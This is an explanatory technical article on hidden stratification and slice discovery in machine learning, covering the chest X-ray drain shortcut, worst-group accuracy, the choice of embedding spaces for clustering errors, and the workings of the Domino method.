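# Inferring hidden subgroups and failure slices from learned representations

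## Hidden subgroups and the task of finding them

Machine learning models that classify images or text are usually judged by their average accuracy on a test set, which can be high even when a model fails badly on some part of the data. If the dataset has labels for that part, such as the patient's sex, the hospital or the camera, researchers can measure accuracy on it separately. Often there are no such labels, and the part is then a hidden subgroup, a meaningful subset of the data whose members nobody has recorded. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built methods that search for hidden subgroups automatically, mostly by looking for regions where errors are concentrated among the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs. A slice is a set of examples that share an attribute, an error slice is one on which the model does clearly worse than elsewhere, and slice discovery is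 the search for error slices that have no label.

The standard example comes from chest radiology. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. CXR-14 has no drain label, so the radiologist labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not. The AUC was 0.94 for cases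 with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model's positive calls were right 90% of the time in the drain subset and 60% of the time in the other.

The overall score of 0.87 was high because drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. But patients with drains have already been diagnosed and treated. The model does worst on the patients for whom detection matters, and a hospital could not tell this from the overall score alone. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general phenomenon hidden stratification.

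The drain label is still missing years later. Researchers studying drains in CheXpert, another public X-ray collection, had to train their own drain classifier and discard every image on which it was unsure (*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, 2026). In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent built a drain detector for the CXR-14 images for the same reason. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) notes that one later set of annotations covers drains in CXR-14, but only for images with pneumothorax. The performance gap has also persisted. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites replications on both collections and similar findings for models built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025),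 large pretrained models with only a linear classifier trained on top did no better than guessing on small pneumothoraces without a drain.

### Embeddings, clusters and groups

A neural network converts an image into a series of lists of numbers, one per layer. The last list before the output is usually called the image's embedding, or representation, and the final layer computes the class scores from it. Images that the network treats alike have embeddings that lie close together. Because a chest drain helps to predict pneumothorax, a model trained to detect pneumothorax tends to encode information about drains in its embeddings, even though it wasn't trained to detect them.

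Clustering exploits this by sorting points into groups by their position alone. The simplest version, k-means, starts from *k* provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the embeddings of the pneumothorax test images and picked out one cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. The same method barely separated two known subclasses in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where their shares differed between the clusters by 3 and 4 percentage points.

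A Gaussian mixture is a softer relative of k-means. It treats each embedding $v$ as a draw from one of $k$ bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of the data in cloud $j$, $\mu_j$ its centre, and $\Sigma_j$ its spread and orientation. Each example gets a probability of belonging to each cloud instead of being assigned to just one. The theory in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) models each hidden subclass as one Gaussian in a suitable feature space, though real embeddings may be much messier.

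They also give a reason to expect that the search can work. If two subclasses of one class had exactly the same distribution in the model's feature space, no clustering could tell them apart. But the model's prediction depends only on those features, so it would also be equally accurate on both. A large accuracy gap therefore implies at least some separation in feature space, though a clustering algorithm may still miss it, as with MURA.

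Why would a model end up with such a gap? Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A group with 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in this sum, and the optimiser can give up on it cheaply. Worst-group accuracy is the score that exposes this. If $z$ is the group an example belongs to, it is

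$$\min_{c}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid z = c\big).$$

Average and worst-group accuracy can be very far apart. In the Waterbirds benchmark, 95% of land birds appear against land and 95% of water birds against water. Sohoni and colleagues report that standard training reaches an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 63.3%. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from non-blond faces and men make up 6% of the blond ones, the figures are 95.7% and 40.3%. The background in Waterbirds, like the chest drain, has a spurious correlation with the label, meaning a link that holds in the training data but need not hold in use.

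### The formal problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, give the definition that much of the later work relies on. An example has an input $X$, a label $Y$ and a vector $S = (S^{(1)}, \dots, S^{(k)})$ of zeros and ones that records its membership in $k$ slices. The slices may overlap, and each corresponds to a concept that an expert would recognise. A model $h$ has degraded performance on slice $j$ if

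$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=1\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[m(h(X),Y) \mid S^{(j)}=0\big] - \epsilon,$$

where $m$ is a performance measure such as accuracy and $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that counts. The right value of $\epsilon$ depends on the application; in their experiments with trained models it is 10 points of accuracy.

A slice discovery method receives the trained model and a labelled dataset of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. It does not receive $S$. It returns slicing functions $\psi^{(1)}, \dots, \psi^{(\hat{k})}$, each of which takes an input and its label and outputs 1 (in the slice) or 0 (outside it). The method succeeds if every true slice $u$ has some slicing function $v$ with

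$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta.$$

The threshold $\beta$ is thus a lower bound on precision, meaning that more than a fraction $\beta$ of the examples the function selects must belong to the slice. In the X-ray case there are two true slices, collapsed lungs without a drain and normal lungs with one. A model that relies on drains will miss cases in the first and raise false alarms in the second.

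This definition does not require high recall, so a function that selects 10 of 500 drainless cases and nothing else passes with perfect precision. It also does not limit the number of functions, so a method that returned thousands of tiny subsets would pass almost trivially. The criterion is useful only when $\hat{k}$ is small enough for someone to look at the output. Because $\psi$ needs the true label, nobody can use it to flag a new patient whose diagnosis is not yet known.

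### Why a model does worse on one slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues sort error slices into three types by cause. A rare slice contributes too little to the average loss for the model to learn it. A correlation slice consists of the examples that break a spurious correlation, such as melanomas without the ink marks that dermatologists draw around suspicious lesions. A noisy-label slice has more wrong labels than the rest of the data, perhaps because annotators disagree about ambiguous examples or an automatic labelling rule works for only one type of scanner.

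There is direct experimental evidence for rarity and label noise. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes with five equally common subclasses each, and trained a network using only the broad class labels. When they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell from 69% to 65% on marine mammals and from 78% to 64% on dolphins. When they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a wrong label, accuracy fell by 5 points on the broad class and by 17 points on mountains.

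In real data the causes occur together, and rarity alone is a poor guide to which subgroups a model will fail on. Degenerative joint disease is the most common of the three abnormalities that a radiologist relabelled in MURA, at 43% of abnormal cases, but the model did worst on it, with an AUC of 0.76. Its signs are faint, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Metal implants make up only 11% of abnormal cases, but the model reached an AUC of 0.98 on them because metal is about the easiest thing to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues count subtle visual features as a separate cause, which the three types above don't cover. Pneumothorax without a chest drain is subtle, relatively rare and affected by a spurious correlation.

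Sohoni and colleagues distinguish between inherent hardness and imbalance, a more useful division for anyone who hopes to repair the model. Inherent hardness is the lowest worst-group error that any model could reach on the task. Imbalance is the part of the failure that arises because standard training neglects small groups, and it can be corrected using knowledge of the groups.

Their toy example has four clouds of points in a plane. The positive class has a common cloud around (4, 4) and a rare one around (−4, 2). The negative class mirrors it, with a common cloud around (−4, −4) and a rare one around (4, −2). A linear classifier computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts positive if the result is above zero. As the rare clouds' share of the data shrinks, standard training settles on equal weights. With $w = (1, 1)$, the common positives score 8 and the rare ones −2, so the model gets nearly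 all of the rare ones wrong. With $w = (-1, 4)$, both score 12, so a good linear classifier exists, and group DRO (training that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss) finds it. No choice of weights would help if the rare positives lay on top of a negative cloud.

Both situations occur in practice. On CelebA, group DRO with the true group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 89.3%, so most of that failure came from imbalance. On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, group DRO raised the AUC on images without a coloured patch (a marker that makes benign lesions easy to spot) only from 0.922 to 0.923. The CIFAR-100 subclasses are equally common by design, yet some scored more than 30 points below their broad class before any images were removed. A list of error slices does not identify the cause of each failure, and paying for more data on an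 inherently hard slice may bring little improvement.

### Reading a slice and training on it

People look for slices for two purposes, which have different requirements. In an audit, a person examines the slice to make a decision, such as whether to deploy the model. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes an audit of an off-the-shelf image classifier that had trouble with race cars and with cars photographed from the inside. A self-driving car company might not care much about missed car interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a great deal about missed race cars. A diagnostic model that is weak on younger patients probably should not be used in a children's hospital. For such decisions, the slice must be coherent, meaning that its members share one attribute that a person can recognise.

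An auditor can also search for subgroups without an algorithm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The auditor can list the subclasses in advance and label them all, which is slow and covers only the subclasses someone thought to list. Or the auditor can read through the errors and hope to spot a pattern, which is how the drain was noticed. Automatic search saves some of this work, though a person must still judge the results. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a report from their own method, Domino, may create false confidence if it shows no problems, because the search can miss slices.

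The other purpose is automatic retraining. An algorithm clusters the training data and passes the cluster assignments as pseudo-group labels to a method such as group DRO. Nobody has to look at the clusters, and they can be impure. In Waterbirds, the cluster that best matched water birds on land contained 91% of them, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. Retraining on such clusters still improved worst-group accuracy. An auditor inspecting the same cluster would see mostly water birds on water and might reasonably discard it. A method can therefore work well for one purpose and be nearly useless for the other.

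### Three claims about a bad slice

Suppose a method returns a slice of 40 examples on which the model is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% overall. This result could be taken to mean three things: the model does worse on the slice in this sample, it does worse on the slice in fresh data from the same source, or it will do worse on the slice after a distribution shift, when the data differ from those it was trained and evaluated on. People easily confuse these claims, which require different evidence.

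A slice's low accuracy in this sample is weak evidence of a real weakness, because the method searched for bad slices. A model that is right 90% of the time everywhere has no weak spots, but its measured accuracy on 40 random examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 40} \approx 4.7$ points. Among 50 such random subsets, the worst will typically fall a little over two standard errors below the mean, at about 79%, so chance alone produces a gap of more than 10 points. To check for this effect in the CIFAR-100 experiment, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class, which made the subclasses meaningless. The variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average. Most of the original variance was therefore real, but about a third as much appeared among meaningless groups.

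To show that a slice's performance gap persists on fresh data from the same source, one has to freeze the slicing function and apply it to held-out data, meaning labelled examples that were not used to train the model or find the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues do this in their benchmark by fitting each method on a validation set and scoring its slices on a separate test set. Gaps that arose by chance mostly disappear in this test. However, their formal problem assumes that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution, so passing the test is evidence about that distribution only.

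What happens after a shift depends on what shifts. If the model has accuracy $a_c$ on slice $c$, and slice $c$ makes up a share $q_c$ of the new data, then

$$\text{accuracy on the new data} = \sum_c q_c\, a_c.$$

In the mildest case, only the proportions of the slices change. A model with 95% accuracy on a slice that covers 80% of the data and 70% on the rest has an overall accuracy of 90%. In a setting where every case belongs to the weaker slice, its accuracy falls to 70%, a drop that anyone who had found the slice could have predicted. An emergency department where no patient has a chest drain yet would be such a setting for a pneumothorax model that is less accurate on patients without drains.

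The harder case is when the $a_c$ themselves change, because the scanner is different or the disease looks different in other patients. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* lists imaging equipment, patient population and the mix of diseases among the reasons a model can do well in one setting and poorly in another. A slice that was harmless at the source can then become the worst one, and the new setting may contain slices of which the source had no examples. The survey of known failures by Eyuboglu and colleagues includes pneumonia models that performed significantly worse at outside hospitals, and whose features identified the hospital very accurately. A search through images from a single hospital could not have found the slice of images from other hospitals.

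In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained on labels for 124 findings, including chest drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 on 2,557 studies, and it was not meaningfully worse on patients without a drain, of whom 65 had a simple pneumothorax. Patients without a drain are the field's most famous error slice, but they don't seem to be one for this model. The lead author's contact address is at the vendor, though Oakden-Rayner is also a co-author. The test cases came from the same population as the training data, and Seah and colleagues call for validation on patients from elsewhere.

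## Choosing the data and the representation to search

A search for error slices needs labelled examples and a vector that represents each one. A poor choice of either can make a slice impossible to find in any later step.

### Why the errors must come from held-out data

A large network usually makes almost no errors on its training set. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on a version of CelebA with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Its training error was close to zero, so errors on the training images could not reveal a weak group. On test images, it correctly classified about 90% of the old men and 54% of the old women. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a separate validation set for the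 same reason.

Even held-out data can contain too few errors to study. Jain and colleagues had this problem with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, because a network trained on all of it reached 93% accuracy. For most of their CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained a weaker network on a fifth of the training images and searched another fifth. The problem is worse in small text datasets. In *Targeted Data Generation*, He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023) searched 436 held-out sentences for the weak spots of a sentiment classifier that was about 94% accurate, which left about 27 errors to divide among 35 clusters.

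The mix of groups in the held-out data also affects the search. Jain and colleagues first used a validation set with equal numbers of old men, old women, young men and young women, which nobody can arrange when the groups are unknown. They then repeated the search on a validation set with the same four-to-one imbalance as the training data. This was harder because there were fewer minority examples to learn from, but the search still detected gender.

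Sohoni and colleagues cluster the training set because they later retrain the model and need a group label for every training example. Their clusters depend on where examples lie in feature space, so they can still form clusters when the model makes few training errors.

### What an accuracy gap guarantees

The obvious space to search is the model's own embedding, which comes from its penultimate layer. A gap in accuracy implies some separation there, and Sohoni and colleagues put numbers on this with a simple construction. Take a class with two equally common subclasses, and suppose the model is right on a fraction $x$ of the first and a smaller fraction $y$ of the second. Now split the class into the examples the model got right and those it got wrong. The shares of the first subclass among the right answers and of the second among the wrong ones are

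$$\frac{x}{x+y} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-y}{2-x-y}.$$

With $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.6$, the shares are 60% and 80%. With $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the two piles are exactly the two subclasses. Within a class, the embedding alone determines which pile an example falls into, so the embedding contains at least as much information about the subclass as the pile does. Guessing the subclass from the pile is correct with probability $(1 + x - y)/2$, which is 65% in the first example, compared with 50% by chance.

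The assumption of equal proportions makes this look better than it usually is. If the weaker subclass makes up a share $\pi$ of the class, its share of the errors is

$$\frac{\pi(1-y)}{\pi(1-y) + (1-\pi)(1-x)}.$$

For $\pi = 0.05$ and the same two accuracies, 17% of the errors come from the rare subclass and 83% from the common one. To isolate a rare subgroup, a clustering algorithm has to find a split that separates it much better than the model's mistakes do, and an accuracy gap doesn't guarantee that such a split exists.

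Sohoni and colleagues also state the calculation for training accuracy. A network that fits its training set perfectly has $x = y = 1$ and no misclassified examples, so the guarantee is useful only on held-out data, where the gap between $x$ and $y$ appears.

The larger limitation is that the implication runs only from an accuracy gap to separation in the embedding. When $x = y$, the bound on the probability of a correct guess falls to 50%, so two subgroups with equal accuracy may lie far apart in the embedding or be completely mixed. This doesn't matter in an audit of current performance, because a subgroup without an accuracy gap is not an error slice, but it matters a great deal for distribution shift. Suppose a network embeds scans from two machines in the same way and handles both equally well. If an upgrade to one machine later causes the network to fail on that machine's scans, no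 clustering of the earlier embeddings could have identified the machine in advance.

### Memorisation and neural collapse

Jain and colleagues compared embeddings from the model's own penultimate layer with embeddings from other networks. For each type of embedding, they fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the model classified an image correctly. With the model's own embeddings, the classifier's ranking of images closely followed the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. The classifier also predicted that the model was correct on every training image, including those from the minority groups. With CLIP embeddings, the classifier identified the minority groups more consistently. Embeddings from Inception, an older network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, were only slightly worse than CLIP's.

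They attribute this to memorisation. A network can fit the few old women in its training set one by one, which gives them embeddings unlike those of the old women in the test set. A pattern learned from the embeddings of one set may therefore not carry over to the other.

This result is compatible with the separability argument, which guarantees only a split between the model's right and wrong answers. Confidence already reflects how close an example is to that boundary, so a search that only recovers the boundary gives an auditor the same list of hard examples as sorting by confidence. It does not show what those examples have in common.

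Neural collapse is a more extreme obstacle. Late in a long training run, the embeddings of all the examples in a class shrink towards the class's average point. If the collapse were complete, there would be nothing left to cluster within a class, but in practice it apparently isn't. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers merged pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, trained a network on the merged labels, and recovered the original classes by clustering.

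Nguyen and Kornblith ran broader tests on BREEDS, a part of ImageNet that groups visually related classes into a hierarchy. They trained networks on broad labels only, clustered the validation images within each broad class, and compared the clusters with the true subclasses. Their main score was adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. With the natural hierarchy, the scores were above zero but low. The scores rose sharply when they assigned subclasses to broad classes at random, so that each broad class contained unrelated things. A network may have to learn separate features for unrelated subclasses, whereas visually similar subclasses can share features. The low scores on the natural hierarchy are discouraging for slice discovery, since the hidden subgroups in real datasets are usually natural subdivisions of a class. However, the BREEDS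 subclasses were not chosen for a gap in accuracy, so the separability argument gives little reason to expect high scores there.

The network's design also matters. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, produced worse clusters than ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The best layer of ResNet-50 was at the end, but in the older VGG-16 it was the first of the three fully connected layers. Sohoni and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained two small networks to tell the digits below five from the rest. The convolutional network separated the individual digits much more clearly than the one without convolutions.

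A layer can contain information about the subclasses even if its clusters match them poorly. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained linear classifiers to predict the true subclass labels from each layer, and the layers where the classifiers did best did not always have the best clusters. They found that training runs differing only in random seed produced clusters that matched the true subclasses about equally well but often grouped different images together. An auditor who retrains a model should therefore repeat the search rather than assume the old slices still apply.

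### Embeddings from another network

An embedding from a network trained on other data avoids memorisation of this training set. Sohoni and colleagues found some support for this when they clustered BiT embeddings, which come from a network pretrained on a very large image collection. Worst-group accuracy after retraining improved substantially, in some cases nearly to the level they reached with the true subclass labels.

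An embedding trained on other data can be useful even if that data is not closely related. Nguyen and Kornblith used networks trained on all or part of ImageNet to cluster photographs of flowers, aerial images of land use and pictures of pet breeds, and the clusters largely matched the classes. They were much less successful with 196 models of car. Pretraining on finer labels helped noticeably only for pets, where ImageNet and the pet dataset shared many classes. A general embedding may therefore miss a medical distinction that depends on a small detail.

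General embeddings also differ in what they treat as similar. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP with DINO, a network trained on images without text. In pairs of images that one network rated as very similar (above 0.8) and the other did not (below 0.5), CLIP tended to match images by object type or visible text, and DINO by colour scheme and other low-level cues. In *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025), CLIP grouped a set of images by words the experimenters had overlaid on them, while the later DINOv2 grouped them by visual content. An auditor who switches between these embeddings can get different candidate slices for the same model and errors.

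Clusters tend to follow whatever varies most visibly in the data, which may not be the attribute responsible for the errors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this for SpRAy, a method that clusters explanations of a network's predictions. On CelebA, the clusters often followed background colour rather than gender, which the experimenters were looking for. On microscope images of tissue, a black bar across a few pictures from one hospital drew attention away from the colour cast that the experimenters wanted to find. The background and the bar may also have been real shortcuts, but the study had no labels to check this.

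For medical images, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) suggests using networks trained on medical images paired with text, because the text can describe acquisition style, anatomy and image quality. Such networks would suit an auditor who needs to name a slice, provided the text mentions the relevant property.

### The frequency spectrum

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, object to searching a model's embeddings at all. Training encourages a network to ignore variation that doesn't help predict the label, such as sensor noise. They argue that the embedding therefore often suppresses the irregularities that make the model fail, so clustering the embeddings cannot reveal them.

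This cannot be literally true of a slice with an accuracy gap, because the gap implies some separation. But a weaker version is plausible. Noise might push an image towards the wrong class and still leave it indistinguishable from images that are hard for other reasons. The embedding would then show that the image is hard but not why.

Their alternative is to describe each image without a neural network. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into waves, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail and grain (high frequencies). Let $S(u,v)$ be the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$. Averaging over all the waves at the same distance $r$ from zero frequency gives one number for each level of fineness:

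$$P(r) = \operatorname{mean}\big\{\, S(u,v) \;:\; u^2 + v^2 = r^2 \,\big\}$$

These numbers form the profile $P_i$ of image $i$. The distance between images $i$ and $j$ is $1 - \text{corr}(P_i, P_j)$. Correlation ignores the overall strength of the signal, so two images count as close if their energy is spread across the frequencies in the same way. The profile can reflect sharpness, noise and the characteristics of the imaging device.

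The averaging also discards direction and position, so the profile is poorly suited to finding an object such as a chest drain. The profile is also sensitive to file handling. Resizing an image alters its high frequencies and padding adds energy to the low ones, so careless preprocessing could produce clusters that reflect only file format.

General embeddings can also capture image noise. Jain and colleagues added light random noise to 10% of their ImageNet training images and to half of the validation and test images. The network's test accuracy was 48.9% overall and 43.0% on the noisy images. Linear classifiers fitted on CLIP embeddings flagged noisy images more reliably than the network's confidence did. However, the images they ranked as hardest were not always noisy. Some of those of the tench, a fish, may instead have shown it in strange positions. Because half the validation set was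 noisy, the pattern was much easier to find than a rare scanner fault would be.

### Three spaces compared on text

He et al. made one of the few direct comparisons of search spaces, judging each by whether its clusters helped to repair the model. Their models predicted sentiment (the SST dataset), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). They clustered held-out examples in three ways: by general sentence embeddings from Sentence-BERT, by the model's own second-to-last layer, and by that layer while requiring all members of a cluster to share a label.

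To test a cluster $c$, they retrained the model $\mathcal{M}$ on the original data plus part of the cluster, which gave a new model $\mathcal{M}'$. They then computed two quantities:

$$GC(c) = \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}', c_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}, c_{\text{val}})$$

$$IC(c) = \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}, D_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}', D_{\text{val}})$$

Generalisation ($GC$) is the gain on cluster members that the retraining did not use. Interference ($IC$) is the drop on the validation data as a whole. A useful cluster has high generalisation and low interference. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

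| Clustering space | SST: generalisation | SST: interference | MNLI: generalisation | MNLI: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Model's own layer | 1.10 | −0.02 | 2.80 | −0.17 |
| Own layer, one label per cluster | 13.19 | 19.30 | 4.34 | 0.23 |

Errors were scattered almost at random across the clusters in the Sentence-BERT space, whereas in the model's own layer a handful of clusters had many errors and most had few or none. The one-label clusters gained the most, but He and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to predict the cluster's label more often, and on SST the damage elsewhere exceeded the gain. They chose to cluster in the model's own layer without using labels. The evidence for this choice is strong on MNLI but weak on SST, where it beat Sentence-BERT by half a point on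 a very small dataset. However, the one-label clusters did better on MNLI by their stated criterion, generalisation minus interference.

They then used the chosen clusters to collect new data. Twelve people each took one high-error cluster and spent up to 90 minutes labelling similar sentences written by the language model GPT-3. A small model trained on the cluster helped select sentences on which it disagreed with the main model, and a sentence went into the new training data if the person's label differed from the main model's prediction. Training a separate model with each cluster's new data raised average accuracy on the targeted clusters from 81.5% to 83.6% on SST and from 60.6% to 65.0% on MNLI. Pooling everyone's data also raised overall accuracy, by 0.55 points on SST and 0.16 points on MNLI. Group DRO on the same clusters lowered average accuracy on the targeted clusters in both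 tasks, so the new sentences probably mattered as much as the choice of space.

On QQP, every space gave clusters with very high interference. Inspection showed that similar question pairs often had opposite labels. Better features cannot fix that, so He and colleagues recommend cleaning the labels.

These findings seem to contradict those of Jain and colleagues, who got better results with a representation other than the model's own layer. But the two studies differ in both task and search method. He and colleagues clustered without using the errors, and clusters in a general embedding reflect whatever varies most, which can be topic, length, style or something else unrelated to the model's mistakes. Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the errors, so it could ignore irrelevant variation. A model's own layer has already discarded much of that variation, which helps clustering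 done without the errors but adds little to a search that already uses them.

### Sparse autoencoders and named concepts

A single number in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the embedding as a longer list in which most entries are zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable concept. As *LatentDiff* (2026) sets it out, the autoencoder turns an embedding $h$ into a list $z$ and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

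$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The matrices $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ usually keeps only the largest few entries and sets the rest to zero.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) compared sparse features with raw embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of toxic comments. A learning algorithm selected comments, received labels for whether each belonged to a given slice, and used those labels to predict which other comments belonged. For a slice based on "disagree" reactions, a linear classifier reached 83.0% accuracy with sparse features after 1,000 labels, and 81.0% with raw embeddings after 3,500. A small neural network did better with raw embeddings, reaching 85.8% after 250 labels, compared with 82.2% after 1,460 labels with sparse features.

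Sparse features thus seem to make a slice easier for a simple classifier to pick out, without adding information that a more flexible classifier could not find in the raw embedding. This is tentative because the raw and sparse features came from different layers and the figures are the best test results across many configurations. The learner also received slice labels, so the experiment shows how easily a known slice can be recognised, not whether a search would find an unknown one.

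Other recent work shows how named features can be used. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) filters the features before clustering so that documents group along a chosen axis, which suits an auditor who already suspects a particular problem. In *BlueGlass* (2025), people inspected the image regions that most strongly activated each feature of an object detector and found a feature for hands. The detector sometimes reported a knife or a phone where there was only a hand. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates a similar search by looking for concepts that a vision transformer uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data.

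*CB-SLICE* (2026) searches the concepts that a model must use to predict the class, so it works only on models that first predict named concepts and then compute the class from them. It recovers known error slices better than its rivals, but its developers think this is probably because it builds slices from errors alone. None of these studies compares sparse and raw features in an unsupervised search for error slices.

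### Which space to use

For an audit of an image model, the evidence favours a general embedding such as CLIP, combined with a search that uses the model's errors. If the clusters will only be used for retraining or data collection, the model's own penultimate layer is a reasonable first choice, especially for text, but the clusters should pass a check of generalisation and interference like He and colleagues' before anyone pays for new data. If the suspected cause is a scanner, a compression setting or noise, a second search on the frequency spectrum is worth adding. Sparse features make sense when an autoencoder for the model already exists and nobody can name the clusters in the raw embedding.

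If the model will be used at a new hospital or with a new camera, the auditor should search at least one representation besides the model's own, because a subgroup that the model handles well today may not form a distinct group in its features.

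## Clustering a model's errors

Clusters based only on the examples' embeddings may be unrelated to the model's mistakes. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that adding each example's loss to its embedding as one more coordinate before clustering often still misses the slices where the model does poorly, probably because a single coordinate has little effect among hundreds of others. Their method, Domino, handles the errors separately from the embedding and gives them an adjustable weight.

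### How Domino works

Domino first embeds every example in a held-out dataset using a network trained on inputs paired with text, such as CLIP for photographs. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar networks on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. The clustering works with any embedding, but Domino needs a text-based one to describe its slices in words.

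The second step shortens the embedding to save time. If the embedding has more than about 256 numbers, Domino uses principal component analysis to find the 128 directions along which the data vary most, and keeps only the coordinates along those directions. This may lose details that few images share, because they contribute little to the overall variation.

Domino then fits a Gaussian mixture, with 25 components by default. Component $j$ has a share $\pi_j$, a centre $\mu_j$ and a spread $\Sigma_j$, as in any such mixture. It also has two lists of probabilities: $p_j(y)$ is how common each true label is in the component, and $q_j(\hat{y})$ is how common each prediction is. In a component of missed collapsed lungs, for instance, $p_j$ would be high for pneumothorax and $q_j$ low. The fit maximises

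$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\; p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\; q_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the shortened embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its true label, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction, and $\gamma$ the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embedding. Each $\Sigma_j$ is diagonal, so a component can be wider along some coordinates than others but cannot tilt. That takes 128 numbers per component, whereas a full covariance matrix would take 8,256.

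The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two calculations. One works out how much of each example belongs to each component:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\, p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, q_j(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{m} \pi_m\, \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)\, p_m(y_i)^{\gamma}\, q_m(\hat{y}_i)^{\gamma}}.$$

The other recomputes every component's centre, spread and probabilities as averages weighted by these shares. The two alternate until the fit stops improving.

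The result depends on where the components start. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started them from k-means clusters of the embeddings, the final slices mixed false positives with correct answers. They now start each component from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts every combination of true label and prediction. A two-class task has four cells, so at least six of the 25 components start in each. A ten-class task has 100 cells, so 25 components can start in only a quarter of them. A user with many classes therefore needs more components or a separate search for each class.

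Finally, Domino ranks the components by the gap between labels and predictions,

$$\sum_{c} \big|\, q_j(c) - p_j(c) \,\big|,$$

and returns those with the largest gaps. If 90% of a component's true labels are positive and 20% of its predictions are, the gap is $0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$.

This ranking compares totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If a component has 50 false positives and 50 false negatives, half its labels and half its predictions are positive, so its gap is zero even though the model got every example wrong. The mixture has the same limitation because it treats the label and the prediction as independent within a component. For given embeddings, it fits those 100 errors exactly as well as 50 true positives and 50 true negatives. Starting the mixture from the cells of the confusion matrix therefore matters a good deal, because each component then starts with mostly one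 type of error.

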